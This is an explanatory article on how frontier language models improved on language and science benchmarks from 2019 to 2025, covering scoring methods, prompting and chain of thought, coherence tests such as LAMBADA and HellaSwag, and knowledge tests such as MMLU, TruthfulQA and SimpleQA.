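# How quickly frontier AI improved on language and science benchmarks, 2019 to 2025

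## What is a benchmark score, and what does it depend on?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. In 2019 the best of these programs wrote short passages that often drifted off their subject. By 2025 the best ones scored higher than recruited experts on graduate-level science questions. Most of the evidence for that improvement comes from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score depends on both the model and how the researchers ran the test.

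A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, often hundreds or thousands of times. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

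The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the predictions fit a large body of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI did not train it specifically to answer questions, but web text contains many questions followed by answers, so a good enough predictor will continue a question with a plausible answer. Developers now train such a "base" model further to turn it into a chat model, which follows instructions.

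A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence when it is released, so the standard changes over time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in February 2019, but fifteen months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark's headline score is usually an average over its questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models independently, keeps the prompt (the text that goes into the model), the response and the mark for every question, as it explains in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Marking is the hard part. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are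 language models themselves. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by restricting the answers a model can give.

The most common restriction is multiple choice. There are two quite different ways to mark it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, did not wait for the model to write anything: they compared the probabilities that it assigned to the options and counted the most probable as its answer. For most tasks they averaged over tokens, so that a long option did not lose merely by being long. For a few, including a set of school science questions, they used a ratio instead:

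score of an option = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the option's probability after a neutral cue, without the question. Dividing by it reduces the advantage of phrases that are common regardless of the question. In the other method, the model writes a reply and software searches it for the chosen letter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the probability method as more common for base models and searching written replies as standard for chat models.

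The chance level on a multiple-choice test is the score that random guessing would get, which is 25% with four options. A model can score below it. In Epoch AI's measurements, three older open models scored 13% to 15% on a four-option science test because they often failed to put their answers in the required form and got no marks for those questions.

Short free-form answers are much harder to get right by guessing. For a question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", a program can check for an exact match with the reference answer or compute an F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. Some newer tests use a second language model to grade answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as an example and warns that the choice of grading model can substantially affect the score.

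Longer text usually needs human judges. Brown and colleagues had people try to tell GPT-3's news articles from ones written by humans. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), people voted between anonymous replies from two of the company's models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. Random voting would give each model 50%. The voters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis but not on some language tasks, so the overall winner depends on the mix of prompts. Human marking is also slow and expensive, and Biderman and colleagues note that people can be biased judges, particularly of factual correctness.

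A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. By September 2024, for example, OpenAI no longer considered the mathematics tests GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) useful for telling frontier models apart. Benchmarks lose precision gradually as scores approach the ceiling. In a toy calculation, the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* converts scores on a very hard mathematics test into a common scale of ability. A score of 50% fixes a model's ability to within about 0.75 points on that scale, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. The exact figures depend on simplified assumptions, but the loss of precision follows from the shape of the curve relating score to ability, which flattens near the top.

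### Examples, written steps and reasoning models

A benchmark score depends heavily on what the prompt contains besides the question. Few-shot prompting places several solved examples before the question. For example, a prompt might give two English words with their French translations, then a third English word for the model to translate. The examples show the model the task and the form of answer without changing its parameters. Prompting with no examples is called "zero-shot", and prompting with one is called "one-shot". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the same GPT-3 model scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with several.

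A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example with only a final number, the model answered 27. When the example also showed its working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, the technique raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

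Writing out steps helps a language model because each new token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so it can use intermediate results later. Wei and colleagues tested some rival explanations. When they had the model print a row of dots before answering, which allowed extra computation but no reasoning, its score stayed about the same. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them.

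In 2022, the person writing the prompt had to ask for a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as reaching a correct solution. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through the steps of the apple problem before answering, even when the prompt gives no instructions about method. OpenAI reported that o1's performance rose steadily both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

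Eight models recur in the comparisons below. The release months of GPT-4 and the full version of o1 come from *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of language-model progress.

| Model | Developer | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | Paragraphs of coherent text from a model with no task-specific training |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion parameters; could pick up a task from examples in the prompt |
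| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Images as well as text as input |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | One model for text, audio, images and video |
| o1 | OpenAI | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full) | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | More reinforcement learning; use of tools such as web search while reasoning |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | A router that sends each request to a fast model or a reasoning model |
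| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | Google's new flagship reasoning model, with text, image, audio and video input |

Like the older models, GPT-4o did not have o1's kind of training, although OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) appeared only four months before the o1 preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system of several models, so a GPT-5 score should be reported with the name of the model that produced it.

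### One model, several scores

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, but testers still run it differently. Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running it. Two prompted the model to think step by step and two did not, and their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same set-up varied by about as much, and with only 198 questions the differences were within sampling error, so the prompts and temperatures may not have caused them.

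Earlier models were far more sensitive to the prompt. Biderman and colleagues ran several small open models on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, in two common styles. The first scores the text of each answer, while the second lists lettered options and scores the letter. Mistral-7B got 50.1% in the first style and 72.4% in the second, but Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is chance level. The gap between the two models was therefore 9.9 points in the first style and 46.5 in the second. Epoch's results suggest that the wording of the prompt now matters little for reasoning models on simple question sets, though its experiment with prompts covered just one model.

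Developers and outside testers also sometimes report different scores for the same model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs and got 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to test settings but could not identify which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models, one per developer, and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, this comparison would have revealed a ten-point exaggeration but not a small one.

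Running a test 16 times and averaging makes the estimate steadier without favouring the model. Using many attempts to choose a better answer is another matter. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American school students, OpenAI reported three results for o1:

- 74% with one attempt per problem
- 83% when the most frequent of 64 answers counted
- 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts

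All three are o1's scores on the same exam. But the benefit varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

Tools can change the task. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code, and cautioned against comparing such results with those of models that lacked this access. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. OpenAI tested o3 at its "high" effort setting, but companies that host open models can unintentionally interfere with such settings. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut off long replies, although the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and that one host never received the effort setting. Such errors usually lower scores, while contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data, can raise them.

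### Comparing a 2020 score with a 2025 score

In 2020, researchers scored GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions by showing it solved examples and comparing the probabilities it gave to the options, with no written reasoning. Where they could, they also tried different numbers of examples on separate practice questions and used the best number for the final test. By 2025, Epoch AI was testing chat models on GPQA Diamond with no examples, asking for a chain of thought and marking the written answer. A reasoning model might write thousands of tokens where GPT-3 wrote none. The difference between two such scores therefore reflects both the improvement in the models and the change in testing method. Written steps alone raised scores on GSM8K by about 30 points.

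Retesting every model under one set of rules would not fully solve this. GPT-3 could not hold a chain of thought of 32,000 tokens, and the smaller models of its time did not benefit from short ones. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services no longer reveal the probabilities that the older method requires. Forcing a reasoning model to answer at once would also prevent it from using the reasoning it was trained to do. Each score in a long series is best read as a record of what a leading model could do under the normal testing practice of its year.

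Some pairs of scores are closer to a controlled comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Kaliaperumal lists results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 with five solved examples in the prompt. Even with the same number of examples, an MMLU score depends on how it is averaged. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over all questions, instead of averaging within each subject first, changes the result by several percentage points, and that many publications leave out which method they used.

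## How much better did models become at writing coherent text?

Coherence includes both local fluency, where each sentence is grammatical and suits the one before it, and consistency, where statements far apart in the text agree with each other. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, illustrate the difference with a chatbot from 2015. It said it was a lawyer when a person asked what its job was, then said it was a doctor when the person asked what it did. Each answer suits its question, but the two contradict each other. A fluent and consistent text can still be dull, so writing quality has to be measured separately.

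Models improved very quickly at writing fluent short passages. By 2020, readers could barely tell short news articles by GPT-3 from those by journalists. Consistency and quality are harder to score, and the best-known tests of the period measure them only indirectly.

### GPT-2's best samples and its ordinary ones

Kaliaperumal describes BERT, the Google model that led language benchmarks in October 2018, as a reading model that could not write a coherent paragraph. Four months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write text that felt close to human quality and stayed coherent for a page or more.

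The best-known example is a news story about unicorns. A person wrote the opening, in which a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story for roughly 300 words. It introduced a biologist called Jorge Pérez, quoted him throughout, and ended with his suggestion that a DNA test could settle where the animals came from. The continuation has the tone and layout of a real science story, but its details are less reliable. The unicorns have a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next.

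This story was not typical output. Radford, Wu and colleagues chose it from ten attempts, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, their technical report on GPT-2. They also note that GPT-2 generally wrote worse when the prompt was this unlike its training data. OpenAI also chose the samples in its announcement by hand, but believed they were fairly representative. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI estimated that about half the samples were reasonable. It did not define "reasonable" or describe a formal count, so the figure is best read as an impression. The model could do much worse on technical or obscure subjects. Typical failures included repetition, sudden changes of topic and physical impossibilities, such as fires burning under water.

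The technical report also contains unselected samples, which give a better idea of GPT-2's ordinary writing. Radford and colleagues took random web articles from outside the training data, gave the model 768 tokens of each and printed the 256 tokens it generated next. The software picked each token at random from the 40 most probable, favouring the more probable ones. For comparison, the researchers did the same with a version of the model less than a tenth the size, with 117 million parameters.

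One of these articles was a history of a Union Army company in the American Civil War. GPT-2's continuation has the right style, full of ranks, regiments and dates, but the details are inconsistent. A corporal is sentenced to death for desertion but remains on active duty. A Captain James Dall, born in 1829, joins the army in 1836, at about age seven. He has a brother also called James. After years as a captain, he is promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank.

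The smaller model made more basic mistakes. It wrote that a soldier from New York was sent "home to England", then switched halfway through the article to a news report about Moscow and Syria. The larger GPT-2 model stayed on its subject better, at least in this example, but still contradicted itself within 200 words. GPT-2 also contradicted itself in an article on Spanish history, dating the Reconquista first to 1092 and 1095 and then, two paragraphs later, to 1229–1492.

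GPT-2 rarely copied its training data word for word. Radford and colleagues searched that data for every sequence of eight words in the model's output. In most samples, less than 1% of the sequences appeared there, compared with a median of 2.6% for genuine, human-written continuations of the same kind of article. The exceptions were famous texts. The Gettysburg Address occurred about 40 times in the training data, and GPT-2 could recite it from the first sentence and a half when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled tokens randomly, it usually drifted away from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens.

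### Predicting the last word of a passage

Individual samples can illustrate a model's coherence, but they are a poor way to measure it. LAMBADA scores one part of coherence by having the model predict the last word of a passage from the text before it. Paperno and colleagues collected the 10,022 passages, which average about 75 tokens each, from unpublished novels.

In one passage, a woman reassures a man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only needs to click the shutter. He nods, throws away his cigarette and takes the ___. The missing word is "camera", which a reader could not guess from the last sentence alone because the man might have taken almost anything.

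To make sure every passage had this property, the researchers first removed passages whose last word was fairly easy for simple language models to guess. Then two people in a row had to guess the word exactly after reading the whole passage. Finally, up to ten other people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one passage in 25 got through the human stages. In more than 80% of these, the missing word also appears earlier in the passage, often as a character's name, so the camera example is harder than most.

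| Model and conditions | Year | Correct last words |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five models tested by Paperno and colleagues | 2016 | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, with common words filtered out | 2019 | 63.2% |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 2020 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, several examples in the prompt | 2020 | 86.4% |

The 2016 result understates how good those models were. On ordinary passages from the same novels, the best of them predicted 21.9% of last words. They failed on LAMBADA partly because the researchers had removed passages that were easy for similar models. But picking a random capitalised word from the passage would have scored 7.3% on LAMBADA, so the models were making almost no use of the earlier sentences.

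GPT-2 has two scores because Radford and colleagues tested it with and without a filter that barred it from answering with very common words, such as "the". Without the filter, most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it, because the model had no indication that the sentence was about to end. The filter raised its score by more than ten points without any change to the model.

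Solved examples in GPT-3's prompt served a similar purpose by showing that exactly one word was missing. They raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest version's by almost 20, so a model had to be fairly capable to benefit. The jump from 63.2% to 86.4% therefore reflects both a better model and a change in method. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 13 points above GPT-2's filtered result and 24 above its unfiltered one.

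Even the smaller gain surprised some specialists. Shortly before GPT-3, doubling model size had raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 points, and some researchers had concluded that ever larger models and datasets were the wrong approach. GPT-3, a much larger model, beat that record by 8 points with no examples in its prompt.

Overlap between test passages and training data probably does not explain these results. When Radford and colleagues left out every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with GPT-2's training data, the model's score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A larger share of LAMBADA was in GPT-3's training data, but OpenAI's checks again suggested that the effect was negligible.

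OpenAI put human accuracy on LAMBADA at over 95%. After GPT-3, better models had little room to score higher. The benchmark also tested only whether a model could carry information across a paragraph, so a model could score 100% and still lose track of a plot over 20 pages.

### Choosing a sensible continuation

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which the model reads the beginning of a video description or a how-to article and chooses the real continuation from four options. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it because models had nearly solved SWAG, an earlier test of the same kind, for the wrong reasons.

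BERT had scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to human level. But when Zellers and colleagues hid the beginning of each description and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. Without the beginnings, it could not have been judging which ending followed sensibly. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise that model's style.

To make the style harder to spot, the researchers used a better writer and a stricter filter:

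1. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, wrote many false endings for each item.
2. BERT learned to separate real endings from false ones on part of the data.
3. On the rest, the researchers replaced the false endings that BERT had easily caught with new ones.
4. They split the data again at random and repeated the process until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
5. People then removed false endings that seemed realistic.

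The remaining wrong answers are mostly absurd to a human reader. One item comes from an article on excuses for unfinished homework, which recommends blaming technology, such as a crashed computer or a broken printer. The correct ending is that most people, including the teacher, have had problems with technology too. BERT chose an ending about flying at high speed on a plane and needing someone to give a traffic report. Zellers and colleagues suggest that BERT chose this nonsensical ending because words such as "plane" and "laptop" fit the theme of technology.

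Random guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, and a majority vote of five people scored 95.6%. After training on tens of thousands of HellaSwag questions, BERT scored 47.3% and the original GPT 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues did not test GPT-2, but another 2019 model with the same number of parameters later reached 75.4%, also after training on HellaSwag questions. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 78.9% with no examples and 79.3% with several, closing about two-thirds of the gap between BERT and people without any training on the task. The best specialised system at the time still scored higher, at 85.6%.

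Zellers and colleagues had also estimated how much computing it would take to reach human level by training larger models. They plotted the accuracy of existing models against training time and extended the line, which gave a billion hours on one good graphics card, or more than 100,000 years. They noted that this assumed no progress in algorithms or hardware. Four years later, in 2023, Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products for businesses, described HellaSwag as "basically solved".

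Solving HellaSwag shows only that a model can reject false endings written by a 2018 model. It does not require the model to write anything. Zellers and colleagues expected the test to become too easy and proposed using stronger models to build a new version whenever it did. That keeps the test difficult, but scores on different versions are not comparable.

### Could readers spot the machine?

GPT-3's developers measured its writing more directly. They gave the model the title and subtitle of a news story and had it write an article of about 200 words. People recruited from the general US population then judged whether a human or a machine had written each article. Random guessing would be right half the time.

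To check that they were paying attention, participants were also shown articles from a deliberately bad model, a small one that wrote without seeing the title and with extra randomness. They judged these correctly 86% of the time. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, 62% for a version with 2.7 billion parameters (somewhat larger than GPT-2), 55% for one with 13 billion, and 52% for the full model, with 175 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the full model was 49% to 54%, so participants' accuracy was not distinguishable from chance, even though they spent more time on articles from larger models.

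The developers repeated the test with longer articles of about 500 words, which might have given readers more chances to notice something wrong. The articles were based on Reuters world news stories, and around 80 people took part for each model. Participants were again right 52% of the time about GPT-3's articles, compared with 88% for the bad model's.

The article that participants caught most often was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his clothes for an awards ceremony. In it, a television presenter tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind. Even so, only 61% of judgements on the article were correct.

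Participants had the most trouble recognising as machine-written an article about a split in the United Methodist Church, on which just 12% of judgements were correct. The article reads smoothly and has plausible figures, quotations and historical background, but it contradicts itself about who is leaving the church. In the opening paragraph, conservatives leave to form a new denomination. A few sentences later, delegates vote for stricter rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings, and the opponents of those rules plan to leave.

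The study is good evidence that GPT-3 had become fluent from one sentence to the next. It is weak evidence of consistency, because readers could miss a contradiction or blame it on a careless journalist. It also did not measure quality, since participants judged only who had written an article. The participants were ordinary internet users, and an editor or someone who had read a lot of GPT-3's output might have noticed the repetition and odd phrasing that its developers listed as signs of machine-written text. The developers also listed factual errors, which a fluent article can easily contain.

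Smaller demonstrations support the same conclusion. After seeing one corrected sentence, GPT-3 turned "The patient was died" into "The patient died" and "Janet broke Bill on the finger" into "Janet broke Bill's finger". The developers printed every correction without selecting the best. The grammar was good throughout, but GPT-3 changed the meaning of a sentence in which Mary arranged for John to rent a house cheap by leaving out the word "cheap".

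### Why longer documents are harder

A model that can write 500 convincing words may still contradict itself over 50,000. Suppose that each new sentence has a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, regardless of how long the text already is. A 20-sentence article would then have about an 82% chance of containing no contradictions, while a 500-sentence report would have less than a 1% chance. This estimate is probably too optimistic because later sentences have more earlier statements to conflict with. The number of pairs that could conflict rises from 45 among ten statements to 4,950 among a hundred.

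Early models could also take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, or very roughly 750 and 1,500 words of English. In a longer story, the beginning eventually dropped out of the input. If a character's sister died in the first chapter and nothing later mentioned it, the model could bring her back in the tenth because her death was no longer in its input. Later models could take in far more text, which removed this obstacle. But models also contradicted text they could still access. In the Civil War sample, GPT-2 contradicted earlier details about Captain Dall even though they were all still in its input.

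Summarising is a modest test of whether a model can keep track of a whole document. Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 points, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 32.8 for the best specialised system. Its summaries looked right at first, but they tended to focus on the end of the article and confuse details, such as how many cars had been in a crash.

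ROUGE also shows why longer writing is hard to score automatically. A good summary in unusual words can get a lower score than a poor one that shares more phrases with the reference summary. A story has no reference text to compare with, so someone has to read all of it and remember enough to notice when it goes wrong, which takes much longer than marking a multiple-choice question.

Quality is harder still to measure, because readers disagree about it. OpenAI avoided the need for an absolute standard by having people vote between o1-preview and GPT-4o. The mixed votes on language tasks suggest that o1-preview's large gain in reasoning did not bring an equal gain in writing. But these votes only rank the two models against each other and don't measure how much either improved on GPT-2.

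### How fast was the improvement?

No single test tracks how coherently models wrote from 2019 to 2025. LAMBADA had little room for improvement left after GPT-3 in 2020, and HellaSwag had little left by 2023. Tests of whether readers can identify machine-written text have a similar problem, because once readers' accuracy falls to 50%, a better model can lower it further only by writing text that seems more human than what people write. Researchers then moved on to other abilities. Kaliaperumal's selected milestones for 2018 to 2026 begin with two collections of language-understanding tasks, continue with MMLU and end with software repair, and none of them measures how well a model writes.

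For short passages, the pace of improvement is still fairly clear, and it was fast. In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the share of LAMBADA passages that OpenAI's leading model got wrong fell from 37% to 24% with no examples in the prompt, even though a filter helped GPT-2. With examples, GPT-3 got 14% wrong. In early 2019, OpenAI needed a few attempts to get one good sample from GPT-2. By mid-2020, people took GPT-3's news articles for human work about as often as real ones.

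After 2023, scores on LAMBADA and HellaSwag could hardly rise any further, however much the models improved, so the flat scores do not show that writing stopped getting better. The steep rise before then is also not evidence that models improved as much at writing novels or long reports. Measuring that progress requires texts of that length and readers who check them from beginning to end.

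## How much more do models know, and how often do they get facts wrong?

A model's knowledge and its reliability need separate measurements. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 factual questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to the other 60, while the second replies "I don't know" to them. They have the same accuracy, but the second is much safer for someone who can't check the answers.

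A model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact, and abstains when it declines to answer. The best models' factual knowledge grew greatly between 2019 and 2025, but their error rates improved much less steadily, and most of the popular tests gave developers little reason to reduce them.

### Answering from memory

In closed-book question answering, the model must answer without consulting documents or a search engine. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) compares this to a student's closed-book exam. Two common tests are Natural Questions, which uses questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

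GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly when its prompt included example questions and answers. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but it gave California as the largest US state by land area and Montana as the state on Montana's western border. It was more accurate when it assigned its answer a higher probability, reaching 63% on the 1% of questions where that probability was highest.

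Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 both tests and compared it with a system that could search 21 million documents and had trained on each test's practice questions.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 14.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3, one example | 23.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-3, several examples | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| Search system with special training | 44.5% | 68.0% |

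GPT-3's result with several examples is the closest match to GPT-2's test, and by that comparison the score on Natural Questions rose about sevenfold in fifteen months. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the search system from memory alone, although *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) warns that GPT-3 may have seen most of the test's questions and answers in training. GPT-3 did much worse on Natural Questions, which Brown and colleagues suggest depends more on fine details from Wikipedia.

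Larger models recall more facts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, reports Natural Questions scores for several model sizes, each with one example in the prompt. A model with 44 million parameters got 0.1%, one with a billion got 4.8%, and Gopher, with 280 billion, got 20.1%. These scores somewhat understate the models' knowledge, because Gopher often added extra information to a correct answer and the automatic marking then counted it as wrong.

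By October 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) described both tests as saturated.

### MMLU: 57 subjects in one score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for university and medical exams.

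One MMLU question describes a patient who has just had his thyroid gland removed and now has low calcium in his blood. It asks which damaged blood vessel explains this. To answer, a model has to work out that the parathyroid glands, which control calcium, have lost their blood supply, and it has to know which artery feeds them. MMLU therefore measures both knowledge and reasoning.

In 2020, most models scored close to the chance level of 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25% to 26%, and the full model scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question-answering tests, scored higher, at 48.9%.

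GPT-3 did much better in some subjects than in others, scoring 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could recite the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also did badly on professional law and on questions about whether an action was morally wrong.

Kaliaperumal gives the later scores up to o1, and OpenAI's published results supply the figure for o3.

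| Model | Release | MMLU score | Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 93% | about 7% |

The MMLU score rose by more than 42 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then by only about 7 points over the next two years. Most of that slowdown comes from the test itself. Only 13.6 points were left to gain after GPT-4, and fewer in practice because some questions are faulty. Kaliaperumal notes that by 2024 four strong models were within 4 points of each other, and that some leaderboards now mark MMLU as saturated and leave it out of their rankings.

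o1 and o3 scored above the 89.8% "expert level" that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for MMLU, but no group of experts took the whole test. The researchers used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams where they could find them and made an educated guess for the rest. The people they tested were non-specialists recruited online, who scored 34.5%.

A model can also average 93% and still be weak in one subject. The smallest subjects each have about 100 of the test set's 14,079 questions. If every question counts equally, a model could get every question in one of those subjects wrong and lose only 0.7 percentage points.

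MMLU gives a model no credit for indicating that it is unsure of an answer. In a separate test, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

### Why larger models repeated more myths

A model that imitates human writing may also repeat human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Just over half of the 817 come from a set that they first tried on GPT-3, dropping any question the model consistently answered correctly.

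One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A mid-sized version of GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, which is exaggerated but close to the truth. The largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues argue that a larger model can be worse here because it is better at predicting what people write, and people often write about the superstition.

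The best performer, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Within each family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. In one family that was not used to choose the questions, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

Part of this gap might come from the scoring, because "No comment" counted as truthful and small models often gave empty answers. When Lin and colleagues required an answer to be informative as well, GPT-3's score fell to 21% and the person's to 87%. But larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question, so evasive answers can't explain the whole gap. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions written in the same style, so the form of the questions was probably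 not the cause either.

Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate web text would help more than making them larger. Later results broadly support this. Several models released soon afterwards scored higher, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its answers, though all remained well below the human score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites further studies in which this kind of training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 result therefore applies to models trained only to imitate text, on questions chosen to expose popular myths. On obscure facts, larger models usually do better.

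### SimpleQA and the option of not answering

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI built it:

1. A person hired by OpenAI wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported it.
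2. The writer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, nearly all of them versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong.
3. A second person answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two people agreed.

A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions. From the disagreements, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable websites gave different dates.

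A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, even tentatively, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is incorrect.

| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
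|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47% |

OpenAI deliberately selected SimpleQA questions that tripped up its models, so GPT-4o's 60.8% does not mean that most of its factual statements in ordinary use were false. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, first reported the results in roughly that way, then published a correction explaining how the questions were selected. Although this selection could have put OpenAI's own models at an unfair disadvantage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different developer, also got fewer than a third right.

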